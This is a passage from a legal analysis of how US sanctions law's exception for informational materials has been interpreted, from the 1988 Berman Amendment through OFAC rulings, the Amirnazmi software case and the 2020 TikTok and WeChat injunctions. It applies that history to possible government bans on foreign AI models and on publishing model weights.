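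The second sentence, the export-control exclusion, withdraws protection from exports that the government controls under two named sections of an older export law, though under one of them only where the controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. It also withdraws protection from exports that would violate the espionage chapter of the criminal code. It does not mention imports. Congress repealed the two named sections in 2018, and how the repeal affected the exclusion is a question of export-control law. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) notes that export-control law has no exception of its own for informational materials.

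### Why Congress passed it

IEEPA originally protected personal communications but had no exception for publications. The Trading with the Enemy Act had none either, and the Treasury had long used it against printed matter from communist countries. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York upheld rules that kept out publications from China, North Korea and North Vietnam. The court reasoned that the rules were meant to stop dollars from reaching hostile governments, and that any effect on publications was incidental.

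By the 1980s the Treasury allowed imports of books and magazines from embargoed countries, but only if the buyer paid into a blocked American account that the foreign seller could not draw on, a condition few sellers would accept. Customs officers also seized several shipments.

In August 1988, Congress responded by amending both IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act through a provision in a large trade act. Casey and colleagues record that Representative Howard Berman introduced the provision, which is why lawyers call the exception the Berman Amendment. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), a dispute over the rights to Iranian films, the federal appeals court for the western states said the amendment was meant to keep the executive from restricting the international flow of materials that the First Amendment protects. The court relied on a 1987 House report.

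The Treasury read the new provision narrowly from the start. OFAC's regulations of February 1989 repeated the statutory examples but excluded anything intangible, such as a telecommunications transmission, from "informational materials". They also kept OFAC's power over works that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. Two lawsuits soon tested how far the statute allowed these limits.

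### Cuban paintings and live television

Ramon Cernuda directed the Cuban Museum in Miami and collected work by artists living in Cuba. According to artistrights.info's *Significance*, he asked OFAC for licences to display it and never received a reply. A few months later, customs officers searched his home and seized the art. In June 1989 he petitioned a federal court in Florida for the return of about 200 paintings.

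The 1988 list included posters and photographs but not original art, and OFAC had excluded paintings from its definition. In September 1989 Judge Ryskamp, in *Cernuda v. Heavey*, called that exclusion unreasonable and ordered the government to return the paintings. He found an "obvious First Amendment orientation" in the amendment's history and reasoned that OFAC could not exclude paintings, which the First Amendment protects, because Congress had wanted to keep the sanctions laws from conflicting with it. In a footnote he suggested that the exception covers every import of ideas and information that the First Amendment protects. Challengers still quote that footnote, although it was unnecessary to the result and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

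The second case had the opposite outcome. The owner of the ABC television network had bought the exclusive American rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana for $8.7 million, and agreed to pass about $6.5 million of that to the Games' organiser. OFAC would not license the deal while a substantial sum was going to Cuba. It would let ABC pay into a blocked account, or import videotapes of the Games as long as ABC did not pay for services in producing them.

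In *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990), Judge John Sprizzo of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the refusal. He thought the phrase "other informational materials" could reasonably be read to include or exclude a live broadcast, and the law at the time required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He also saw a constitutional reason for caution, since a broad exception would limit the president's ability to conduct foreign affairs through embargoes. The result was odd, because the exception protected a tape of a swimming race but not the same pictures sent by satellite.

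Congress removed that distinction in April 1994 with the Free Trade in Ideas Act, which added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The act also settled the dispute over paintings by adding artworks to the list. The conference report, the House and Senate negotiators' explanation of the final bill, said the 1988 law was meant to stop embargoes from restricting "information that is protected under the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution". It said the Treasury had read the law more narrowly than Congress intended, but that the amendment would address only some of those readings. The government has relied heavily on that last statement since.

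ABC might therefore lose the same case today on a different ground. OFAC could no longer object that a broadcast is intangible, but it could still object that ABC was paying millions of dollars for footage of races that had not yet taken place.

### What OFAC protects and what it leaves out

OFAC writes separate regulations for each sanctions programme, but the commentary *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* describes their definition of informational materials as generally boilerplate. These definitions include some restrictions that are not in the statute. Under one current definition, *Information or informational materials* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an artwork counts as informational material only if it falls under one of three headings in the customs tariff.

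The central restriction concerns timing. OFAC protects materials that are "fully created and in existence" on the date of the transaction. An American may buy a finished Iranian novel and print it. The Iran regulations do not let the same publisher pay an Iranian novelist an advance for a book that she has yet to write, although a reader may prepay for a magazine subscription. Other exclusions follow from the same idea:

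- An American may not make a "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" to someone else's material under the exemption, as opposed to passing it on as it is.
- Marketing and business consulting services are outside the exemption, even when the thing to be marketed is a book.
- Helping to produce or create new material is also outside it, whether or not the helper is the main author.

Under OFAC's Iran regulations, technology and software can sometimes be informational material. But the exemption does not cover software that is subject to the Commerce Department's export rules, or goods, including software, that are exported for use in transmitting data.

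Section 1702(b)(3) does not mention a date of creation. OFAC's best support in the text is the words "importation" and "exportation", because nobody can import a book that does not exist, and a buyer at that stage is paying for the author's labour, which is a service. The obvious reply relies on the word "indirectly". If a writer cannot afford to finish a book without an advance, a ban on the advance indirectly prevents the book's importation into the United States.

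A February 2003 OFAC ruling on databases comes closer to modern software. It held that giving a customer in Iran access to a database of exempt material was itself exempt, as was a search function that only searched and sorted that material. The ruling did not extend to other products offered with the database, or to technical and customer support. In December 2003, OFAC again distinguished basic information from services "beyond the mere dissemination of information in-being". A program that composes something new in reply to a question looks more like the second kind, though OFAC was not considering anything like today's AI models.

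### The dispute over editing manuscripts

The rule against alteration soon caused problems for publishers. On 30 September 2003 OFAC ruled that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing badly chosen words in a manuscript by an author in Iran could produce a "substantively altered or enhanced product". An American journal could therefore print an Iranian chemist's article unedited, but might need a licence to correct its mistakes.

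OFAC retreated in stages. After meeting representatives of the publishing industry, it ruled on 2 April 2004 that style and copy editing were exempt. On 19 July it told newspapers that they could also edit an Iranian author's article to make it more cohesive or more argumentative. Several groups of publishers and writers sued in the autumn, as did the Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, who wanted to publish a memoir in the United States. On 17 December OFAC issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, for transactions "necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing".

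The publishers got most of what they wanted, but no court decided whether the September ruling had been lawful. OFAC settled by granting a licence, which permits something the government claims the power to forbid, so it avoided conceding that the exception had protected the editing all along. It also kept the power to amend or withdraw the licence, which it would not have over an act of Congress.

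### Chemical-engineering software for Iran

The fullest appeals court decision on OFAC's reading concerns a computer program. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, ran a Pennsylvania company that sold a product called ChemPlan. The Justice Department's *Indictment* of July 2008 called it a proprietary database and software system. Judge Scirica (2011), in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, described its two functions. As a database, it broke chemical processes down into their parts, using both public facts and Amirnazmi's own analysis. As a planning tool, it let users change the inputs to see how, for example, different market conditions would affect the cost of running a proposed plant. ChemPlan attracted manufacturers including Dow Chemical.

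In 1997 Amirnazmi sold a ChemPlan subscription to Iran's state-owned National Petrochemical Company for $64,000 and went to Iran to demonstrate it. An $18,000 update followed. He later offered to tailor the product to the company's needs, met President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in New York in 2006, and by 2008 had signed a new $270,000 licensing agreement. He also made agreements to supply technology for chemical plants. In June 2008, the day after customs officers questioned him a second time, he called OFAC's hotline and asked whether putting public documents on a website would be exempt, but did not explain what ChemPlan did.

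A jury convicted him on ten counts, four of them under IEEPA, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal he argued that two of the IEEPA convictions should be overturned because ChemPlan conveyed scientific and price information and was therefore exempt. He said OFAC's rule about works "fully created and in existence" could not remove that exemption, because an agency may not take away by regulation what Congress has protected by statute. He cited *Cernuda* to argue that the exception covers anything the First Amendment protects. But he did not argue that the conviction violated the First Amendment, so the court did not consider whether it did.

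The appeals court in Philadelphia applied *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. It found OFAC's reading permissible, mainly because Congress knew in 1994 that OFAC had excluded both intangible materials and materials not yet created from the exception, but overrode only the first exclusion. Scirica inferred that Congress accepted the second. As he summed up OFAC's distinction, the agency may regulate material made to a particular buyer's specifications but not mass-produced material in a standard format.

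The court held that a reasonable jury could have found that ChemPlan was not fully created when Amirnazmi sold it, and it upheld the convictions. A technician who had worked for his company testified that each package was "specifically tailored to the end user". Users could enter their own data and generate customised reports, and Amirnazmi had promoted the program as a "dynamic tool".

The decision is narrow. The court assumed, without deciding, that software like ChemPlan could be informational material. The jury returned a general verdict, so nobody knows whether it thought ChemPlan was unfinished or was never informational material at all. The appeals court only had to decide whether a rational jury could have convicted on this evidence.

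The reasoning about dynamic software also conflates customization with interactivity. A program that an engineer rewrites for one customer is unfinished until the engineer has done the work, but a program that gives different answers to different inputs may have been finished for years, just as a pocket calculator is complete before anyone presses a key. The evidence in Amirnazmi's case included both kinds of program, so Scirica did not need to distinguish them. A later court would need to do so if it were dealing with a standard product that responds to its user.

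Amirnazmi also argued that the regulations were too vague to support a criminal conviction, citing the changing rulings on manuscripts as proof. Scirica thought the rulings showed the opposite, because the publishers had told OFAC exactly what they did, whereas Amirnazmi had asked a general question and withheld the facts. The government also had to prove that he broke the rules wilfully, which protects people who make an honest mistake. A developer with doubts about a new order would be well advised to send OFAC a full written description of its product.

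### What the end of *Chevron* changes

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view but may not adopt it merely because the statute is ambiguous and the view is reasonable. Both *Capital Cities* and *Amirnazmi* depended on deferring to the agency in that way.

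*Amirnazmi* probably remains good law in its own circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The Supreme Court wrote that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. Courts in California and Washington, where a challenge to an order on AI would more likely begin, never had to follow *Amirnazmi* and can now consider OFAC's rule afresh.

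The government would still have arguments there. *Loper Bright* allows extra respect for a reading that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has held ever since. OFAC published its rule on uncreated works within six months of the 1988 amendment and has kept it for more than 35 years. The government could also argue that Congress approved the rule by leaving it in place when it amended the statute in 1994, an inference that doesn't depend on *Chevron*. But that inference is weaker than Scirica suggested, because the conference report said the amendment dealt with only some of the Treasury's unintended readings. Congress may have left the rest for later without approving of them.

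Section 1704 gives the government a better argument. It lets the president issue regulations under IEEPA, "including regulations prescribing definitions". Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may let an agency define a term, and a court then checks only whether the agency has stayed within the limits of the grant. A challenger would reply that section 1704 allows definitions that may be necessary "for the exercise of the authorities granted" by the act, and that section 1702(b) lists things over which the act grants no authority. If the president could define "information" as he liked, he could give himself the power that Congress withheld, and it would be strange if Congress had intended that. The challenger's argument seems stronger, although no appeals court has settled the question.

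### Advice given in person

Sometimes a person carries knowledge across the border. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who worked on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. The department refused, but he went anyway in April 2019 and spoke there. Prosecutors charged him under IEEPA with conspiring to provide services to North Korea, alleging that he had advised his audience on using the technology to evade sanctions.

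Griffith argued that he had given a general talk about material anyone could find on the internet. If that was all he did, the exception would seem to cover it, since the information already existed and he exported it by speaking. The prosecution answered that he had supplied a service by giving advice for a particular audience with a particular purpose. In *United States v. Griffith* (2021), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge before trial. Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison the following April.

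Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the two accounts, so the case is only modest authority on what the exception means. But it does show how prosecutors can avoid the exception. Most sanctions regulations prohibit exporting services as well as goods, and an expert who answers a customer's questions is providing a service even if every fact in the answers is public. It is unclear when a lecture becomes a consultation, and a speaker who misjudges this risks prison.

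### The Justice Department's definition of 2025

The narrowest official reading of the exception comes from a rule meant to keep large collections of Americans' personal data away from China, Russia and a few other countries. The Justice Department issued the rule under IEEPA, and it took effect in April 2025 as part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 202.502 uses the statute's own words to exempt "information or informational materials" from the rule, and a separate section defines the term.

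That definition, also headed *Information or informational materials* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is "limited to expressive material". It lists the twelve statutory examples and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". It introduces the examples with "includes", where the statute has "including but not limited to".

The definition also adopts OFAC's exclusions for uncreated and altered material, with an example of each. In the first, an American agrees to build a dataset with the fields and date range that a foreign buyer specifies. The exemption does not cover the dataset because it does not exist when they sign. In the second, a company offers, for a fee, to link records about the same people across several databases it already owns. The department treats the linking as a substantive enhancement, even though every fact in the combined file existed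 beforehand.

The regulation doesn't give a reason for limiting the exception to expressive material, but the practical need for a limit is clear. A file showing where a million Americans slept last night is information in the ordinary sense. If the exception covered it, the department could not use IEEPA to stop a data broker from selling it to a buyer in Beijing, and much of the rule would be unlawful. OFAC's test about the date of creation would not have been enough to exclude the file, because a finished database already exists when it is sold.

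The Justice Department and Treasury's OFAC therefore define informational materials differently under the same statute. The Justice Department's definition excludes everything technical or functional, while OFAC's Iran regulations accept that some technology and software can qualify. The Justice Department's definition applies only to its own data rule and would not automatically govern an order about AI. But a president who wanted to regulate model weights could copy it into a new regulation, and the government could cite the data rule as a recent precedent. A challenger would reply that two such different definitions cannot both be the best reading of the statute.

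### The broad reading and the narrow reading

On the broad reading, the exception covers any information that crosses the border, whether or not it expresses anything. The plainest support for this reading is Congress's 1994 amendment. The 1988 text protected a list of things "or other informational materials", and a court could fairly assume that the "other" materials had to resemble those on the list. The present text puts "any information" first and introduces the list with "including but not limited to", so the examples no longer limit the category. Some of the examples are also storage media, and a CD ROM in 1994 was as likely to hold a program or a parts catalogue as a film.

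The best argument for the broad reading comes from the export-control exclusion, which removes from the exception any export that would violate the espionage chapter. That chapter covers things like code books, blueprints and maps of defences, which are highly technical and functional. Congress would have had little reason to exclude them if the exception protected only expressive works. The government could answer that legislators often add exclusions just to be safe, which is true but does not explain the rest of the wording.

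Supporters of the narrow reading point out that the act lists "information" alongside books, films, photographs, paintings and news feeds, which are all things that people read, watch or listen to. Judges often interpret a general word in light of the examples beside it. The word also needs some limit, because a payment instruction to a bank is information, and if the exception protected every such message, the president could hardly run financial sanctions, the main use of the act. The conference report also supports this reading, since it described the protected category as information that the First Amendment protects. That may be smaller than all information, though how much smaller depends on how far free speech protection extends to code and data.

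The broad reading, under which technical material can qualify for the exception, fits the words of the statute better, and those words matter more after *Loper Bright*. OFAC's separate rule about material made to order is easier to defend, because the statute protects the import and export of information and does not mention the work of creating it. A court could therefore reject the Justice Department's limit to expressive material and still let OFAC regulate a program that an engineer builds for one foreign customer.

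## The TikTok and WeChat orders of 2020 in court

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two apps, TikTok and WeChat. By early December, federal judges in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Washington had blocked both bans. The cases involved services that millions of Americans used every day, whereas earlier disputes over the informational-materials exception had involved particular goods or deals, such as a collection of paintings or a software contract. The TikTok and WeChat cases are the closest precedent for the foreign-model ban.

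### What Trump and the Commerce Department ordered

In 2020, TikTok, a short-video app, belonged entirely to the Beijing company ByteDance and had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, from the Chinese company Tencent, combines messaging, calls, social media and payments. It had about 19 million regular users in the United States, many of whom relied on it to reach people in China, where the government blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter.

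On 6 August 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13942 against TikTok and Executive Order 13943 against WeChat. Both orders relied on an existing emergency over foreign technology supply chains, which he had declared in Executive Order 13873 in 2019 and renewed that May. In both, he argued that the app collected huge amounts of information about Americans, which the Chinese Communist Party might obtain, and that the party might also use the app for censorship and disinformation.

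Neither order specified which dealings it prohibited. Each left that to the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, who had 45 days. He issued both lists on 18 September. They did not forbid Americans to use the apps, but they cut off the services that the apps needed:

- App stores could no longer offer the apps or their updates.
- Hosting companies could no longer run servers for the apps.
- Content delivery networks, which store copies of videos near the viewer so that they load quickly, could no longer serve the apps.
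- Internet carriers could no longer make direct arrangements to carry the apps' traffic.
- Developers could no longer build the apps' code or functions into other software in the United States.
- In WeChat's case only, businesses could no longer use the app to move money to or from people in the United States.

All the WeChat bans and the TikTok app-store ban were to begin on 20 September, but Ross postponed the TikTok ban by a week, to 11:59 pm on 27 September. Chesney (2020), in *TikTok Wins Round One*, credits TikTok's early escape from sanctions to its proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart. The other four TikTok bans were to begin on 12 November, which was also ByteDance's deadline for selling TikTok's American business under a separate order. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, was enforcing that order.

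The government had little trouble meeting the requirements of a foreign threat and foreign property, since both apps had Chinese owners. WeChat's users said they were not challenging the 2019 emergency. TikTok creators argued that the ban didn't respond to that emergency and so needed a new declaration under section 1701(b), but the judge decided their case without ruling on that argument.

### The WeChat injunction

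WeChat's users sued in San Francisco on 21 August, four weeks before Ross published his list. Some of them had formed a nonprofit, the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance, to bring the case. Tencent was not a plaintiff. At first the users mainly argued that the order was too vague, because people could be penalised for "transactions" that Ross would define only on the day enforcement began. The government replied that the suit was premature because Ross had not yet defined them. On 16 September it promised not to penalise people merely for using the app to exchange messages.

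The promise did not help the users much, because an app without hosting is useless even to someone who may lawfully open it. Ross said publicly that WeChat would, for practical purposes, shut down in the United States. The users amended their complaint as soon as the list appeared, and Judge Laurel Beeler held hearings on three consecutive days. On 19 September, the day before the bans were due to start, she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a measure while the case continues.

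In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Judge Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based her ruling on the First Amendment. She found "serious questions" about whether the ban censored speech in advance. Many Chinese speakers with limited English had no workable substitute for WeChat. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity whose WeChat group had 420 members, many of them elderly. She had tried to move them to other apps with little success. Beeler accepted that China's activities raised significant security concerns, but she saw "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. She noted that the government could have taken other steps, such as keeping the app off official devices.

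The users also argued that the ban exceeded IEEPA because the act protects personal communications, but Beeler did not base her injunction on that claim. Her decision could therefore help someone making a free-speech argument against an AI order, but it offers no guidance on what counts as informational material.

### Business services or content

That question came up in the two TikTok cases, both filed on 18 September. TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington, where Judge Carl Nichols ruled on the app-store ban on 27 September and on the whole list on 7 December. Douglas Marland, Cosette Rinab and Alec Chambers, who made a living from TikTok videos, brought *Marland v. Trump* in Philadelphia. Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for them on 30 October (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020).

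The government mainly argued that it had regulated business services, not content. Ross's list, by its terms, covered only "business-to-business transactions" and did not apply to information that users exchanged on the app. On this view, an order that Apple stop distributing TikTok regulates Apple's commercial dealings and does not ban any videos.

In his September ruling in *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al*, Nichols (2020) rejected this argument because section 1702(b) also forbids indirect regulation. The bans were meant to reduce the number of Americans on TikTok, eventually to zero, and people who cannot use the app cannot exchange videos on it. He added that the exception expressly protects "commercial" imports and exports, and that Congress would have had no reason to include that word if rules about business dealings could never violate the exception.

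TikTok compared itself to a news wire, which is on the statutory list of examples. Nichols found the comparison helpful because TikTok, like a news wire, exists mainly to carry protected material from one person to another, and the exception applies whatever the medium of transmission. Beetlestone likewise thought short videos clearly resembled the films, artworks and photographs on the list.

Nichols noted that by December the government was not claiming that the material shared on TikTok fell outside the phrase "information or informational materials". That makes his ruling less useful to an AI developer, because a challenger defending DeepSeek's model would have no such concession to rely on. Ross's list also banned distribution of TikTok's "constituent code", but neither judge had to decide whether the code itself was informational material, because blocking the software would block the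 videos.

### How far "indirectly" reaches

The government's better argument was that the word "indirectly" must have some limit. Almost any sanction on a publisher or an internet company makes some exchange of information harder. The government warned that if this were enough to invalidate a sanction, the act would contain an "IEEPA-free zone" that foreign adversaries could exploit, and freezing a media company's assets would be pointless. It proposed that an order should violate the exception only when its purpose is to regulate information, not when it affects information incidentally.

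Beetlestone rejected the proposed limit and considered the ban's effects. She reasoned that Congress had passed the Berman Amendment to stop the government from excusing such harm as incidental. She acknowledged that some effects would be too slight to matter, as with the travel restrictions in *Walsh v. Brady*, and that an asset freeze might sometimes be lawful for this reason. But she did not consider it a slight effect to prevent 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with 600 million people abroad. She also wrote that Congress had deliberately created an IEEPA-free zone.

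Nichols had mentioned both purpose and effect in September. In his December ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he agreed with the government that purpose is what matters. He reasoned that a court can't tell whether an order regulates something indirectly without knowing what the order is meant to achieve. An order therefore violates the exception only if controlling protected material is among its aims. If it has some other aim and merely makes an exchange of information harder, the burden is incidental and the act allows it.

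The government still lost because of the reasons it had given for the bans. Nichols looked for the bans' aims in Trump's order and in the Commerce memorandum that Ross had relied on. Both described the flow of Americans' data to China and the spread of Chinese propaganda in the United States as threats. The memorandum listed "text, images, video, and audio" as examples of the data at issue. Propaganda and video are both information, so the bans aimed to control information by cutting off the businesses that carried it. Government lawyers argued that the bans targeted only TikTok's commercial dealings, but Nichols would not let them replace the reasons that officials had given at the time.

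He illustrated the distinction with the *New York Times*. If the paper were smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, the president might be able to shut it down without indirectly regulating news. But the president could not shut it down to keep Russian propaganda out of the country, even if the order were addressed only to the paper's banks and ink suppliers.

The two approaches could lead to different results for an AI order. Suppose Commerce banned DeepSeek's app and wrote in its memorandum only that the software could sabotage American computers, without mentioning censorship or the content of the model's answers. Under Nichols's approach, the ban would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Under Beetlestone's, the careful drafting would not help if the model's answers are protected, because Americans would lose access to them whatever the memorandum said. Nichols's test also depends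 on the memorandum giving the real reason for the ban. A judge who suspected a pretext could cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

Nichols's reading fits *Walsh*, which judges in Washington must follow, more closely. In that case, the appeals court relied on the government's stated goals of depriving Cuba of hard currency and making a political statement against its regime. Beetlestone's reading fits the history better, because the Treasury had defended its restrictions on publications before 1988 in much the same way. An appeals court would have to choose between the two readings or take a middle position, such as asking whether a ban mainly restricts the exchange of information.

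### Videos that did not exist yet

The government also invoked OFAC's rule that the exception excludes material not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. It argued that the exception does not protect most TikTok videos because they do not exist until a user opens the app and makes them.

In September Nichols answered that people can film a video with an ordinary phone camera and post it later, in which case it is finished before it reaches TikTok. In December he criticised the rule itself. It appeared to put every regulation of marketing and production services outside the exception, even one adopted to control information, and he thought the statute did not allow that. He also noted that the Commerce memorandum had not relied on the rule, which government lawyers first raised during the lawsuit.

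Beetlestone had less freedom, because *United States v. Amirnazmi*, the case about chemical-engineering software, was binding in Philadelphia. She declined to enter what she called a "metaphysical debate" about when a video begins to exist. She read *Amirnazmi* as distinguishing material made for one buyer from material meant for a wide audience. The government may regulate material made for one buyer, she reasoned, because doing so has little effect on the general exchange of ideas, but TikTok videos were plainly meant for a wide audience.

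Both judges wrote before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so Nichols's criticism of OFAC's rule would be easier to defend today. Beetlestone's distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, which sends each answer to one person but offers the same service to millions.

### Personal messages, espionage and national security

IEEPA also gives the president no power over any "personal communication, which does not involve a transfer of anything of value". The government argued that TikTok messages do involve something of value, because some creators earn money from them and TikTok profits from having users on its platform.

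Nichols accepted that some posts have commercial value but thought that a great many comments and private messages have none. He reasoned that the value has to pass between the people communicating, so a company's profit from carrying the message does not count. The statute lists letters, telegrams and telephone calls, and the companies that carry those have always charged to do so. If that revenue removed protection, the limit would protect almost nothing. He therefore found a likely violation of this limit as well. Beetlestone did not need to rule on it.

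The government's Espionage Act argument was much weaker. Its lawyers suggested that sending data about American users abroad might violate the espionage chapter and so fall outside the exception. Nichols found it implausible that a chapter about defence secrets covered people's films, photographs and artworks, or even the personal information they share on TikTok.

Section 1708, which Congress added to IEEPA in 2014, lets the president block the property of foreigners who steal American trade secrets through cyberspace. The government argued that this proved Congress wanted IEEPA to reach internet companies. Both judges replied that sanctions under section 1708 must still respect the exception. By the same reasoning, the Treasury could use the section to freeze the bank accounts of a Chinese laboratory that stole an American model, but the theft would not by itself let the government stop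 Americans from receiving informational material that the laboratory publishes.

The government also claimed more broadly that Congress had reserved oversight of emergency measures for itself and that courts could not review them. Goldman, a law professor, openly derides this claim in the blog post *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*. Beetlestone acknowledged that declaring or continuing an emergency may be a political question, but held that courts can decide whether the measures stay within the power Congress delegated. Nichols agreed that he could review Commerce's actions.

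The judges still considered national security when they weighed the harm to each side. Nichols said the government had provided "ample evidence" of a threat from China, although its evidence about TikTok was less substantial. Beetlestone said the government described the threat in hypothetical terms. Neither judge thought these concerns could justify a measure that Congress had probably forbidden.

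### The alternative that Commerce ignored

In December Nichols gave another reason for blocking the list, unrelated to information. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, forbids them to act arbitrarily, and an agency usually breaks that rule if it fails to consider an obvious alternative.

The alternative here was a sale. The Commerce memorandum said that only a complete sale by ByteDance could reduce the risk TikTok posed. Negotiations were under way, but Ross did not make his bans conditional on their failure. The government's lawyer conceded in court that the November bans would have taken effect even if ByteDance had already sold the app. Nichols found that TikTok was likely to win on this ground, which he said would have justified an injunction by itself.

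A department writing an order about AI could avoid this mistake fairly easily by explaining in writing, before it banned a model, why milder measures were inadequate. Such measures might include removing the model from government devices or requiring an American company to host it. The explanation would answer the procedural complaint, but the order would still be unlawful if it violated the exception.

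### How a challenge works in practice

Each group of plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction because a final judgment would have come too late. The TikTok company appears twice below because Nichols first ruled only on the ban that was about to take effect.

| Who sued | Filed | Injunction | Days | Main ground | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat users | 21 August | 19 September | 29 | First Amendment | The WeChat bans |
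| TikTok and ByteDance | 18 September | 27 September | 9 | IEEPA's limits on information and personal communications | The TikTok app-store ban |
| Three TikTok creators | 18 September | 30 October | 42 | IEEPA's limit on information | The whole TikTok list |
| TikTok and ByteDance | 18 September | 7 December | 80 | Both IEEPA limits, and failure to consider a sale | The whole TikTok list |

The government's deadlines largely determined how quickly the courts ruled. Nichols held a hearing on a Sunday and ruled the same day, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin. None of the bans on either list took effect. A developer facing an order with a start date could reasonably hope for a similarly quick ruling, but an order that took effect immediately would keep the model offline until a judge could hear the case.

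Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour them. Courts differ on how strong the legal argument must be, so the choice of court could decide a close case. Nichols asked for a "clear showing". In Philadelphia the chance of success must be "significantly better than negligible, but not necessarily more likely than not". In San Francisco, serious questions can be enough if the plaintiffs stand to lose much more than the government does.

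TikTok proved irreparable harm mainly with evidence about its growth. It had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and people who leave a social network tend not to return. It also said advertisers and potential employees would go elsewhere. An AI company could make a similar argument about business customers, who would have to move their software to a rival's model within days and might not want to move it back.

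The creators showed that they would personally lose income. Beetlestone's opinion, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020), records that Rinab earned between $5,000 and $10,000 per video and that Chambers received $12,000 for promoting a chewing gum brand. All three creators had millions of followers or close to it, and they said they had tried and failed to build an audience on competing apps. Courts usually treat lost income as repairable because a defendant can pay damages later. But the APA does not allow damages against the government, so the creators could not have recovered the money.

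On 26 September, however, Judge Beetlestone had refused the plaintiffs' first request for an emergency order against the app-store ban because they had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm. The ban would have stopped new downloads and updates, but people who already had TikTok could have kept using it for some weeks. Someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model would have the same difficulty challenging a ban on further downloads. The developer, or a business that needed the next version, would be a better plaintiff.

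The president is not an "agency" under the APA, so the TikTok plaintiffs directed their APA claims at Ross's list. Beetlestone added that courts can stop officials from carrying out an unlawful presidential order even without the APA. But the APA gives challengers more arguments, including that the agency ignored alternatives. If a president delegates an AI order to Commerce, challengers can use all of these arguments against the department's actions.

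Courts normally require plaintiffs to post a bond in case an injunction turns out to be a mistake. Both judges in the TikTok cases waived the bond because a delay would cost the government no money.

### Who benefits from an injunction after *Trump v. CASA*

The injunctions of 2020 protected everyone who used the apps. The government argued that the creators' injunction should cover only the three people who had sued. Judge Beetlestone asked how that could work, and neither side had an answer. A hosting company serves the app as a whole and cannot keep it running only for Marland, Rinab, Chambers and their followers, so she blocked the list of prohibited transactions nationwide.

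Nichols issued his December injunction even though Judge Beetlestone's was already in force, because the government had appealed hers and a court could lift it at any time. He also refused to limit his order to messages that cross a border and have no commercial value, because he thought a preliminary injunction was poorly suited to such fine distinctions.

In *Trump v. CASA*, a June 2025 case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held six to three that federal judges probably have no power to block a policy for everyone merely because it is unlawful. An injunction may give complete relief to each plaintiff who has the right to sue, even if other people benefit incidentally, but it may not go further than that.

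The TikTok injunctions would probably survive that rule. TikTok was a plaintiff, and it would not get complete relief unless Apple could distribute the app and Americans could download it. Beetlestone's reasoning also still holds, because she started from the same principle of complete relief and found that no narrower injunction was practical.

The new rule would matter more for an order that covered many AI companies. If Commerce banned all American developers from publishing weights and only Meta sued, an injunction could let Meta publish and leave the ban in force for everyone else. Small laboratories and universities would have to bring their own cases, and many could not afford to.

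They might still get wider protection. One company could sue on behalf of a class of similar developers, which *CASA* allows if the class meets the usual requirements. Or a developer could ask the court to set the rule aside for everyone under the APA, though the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the APA permits that. The possibility of APA relief gives challengers another reason to prefer an order that comes from Commerce to one that the president signs and enforces without an agency rule.

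### Appeals without an answer

The government appealed rulings from all three courts. On 8 October it filed its *Notice of Appeal* (2020) against Nichols's first ruling, and on 12 November, the day the remaining bans would have begun, it appealed against Beetlestone's. In late October the federal appeals court for the western states refused to suspend the WeChat injunction while it considered the case. *Marland v. Trump*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, summarises a friend-of-the-court brief, which warned that the government's reading of the exception would let it sanction news organisations.

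None of the appeals courts decided whether the bans were lawful. President Biden took office in January 2021, and his administration asked the courts to put the cases on hold. On 9 June he revoked both Trump orders with Executive Order 14034, which kept the 2019 emergency in place and required Commerce to use general criteria to assess apps connected with foreign adversaries. The government then dropped its appeals.

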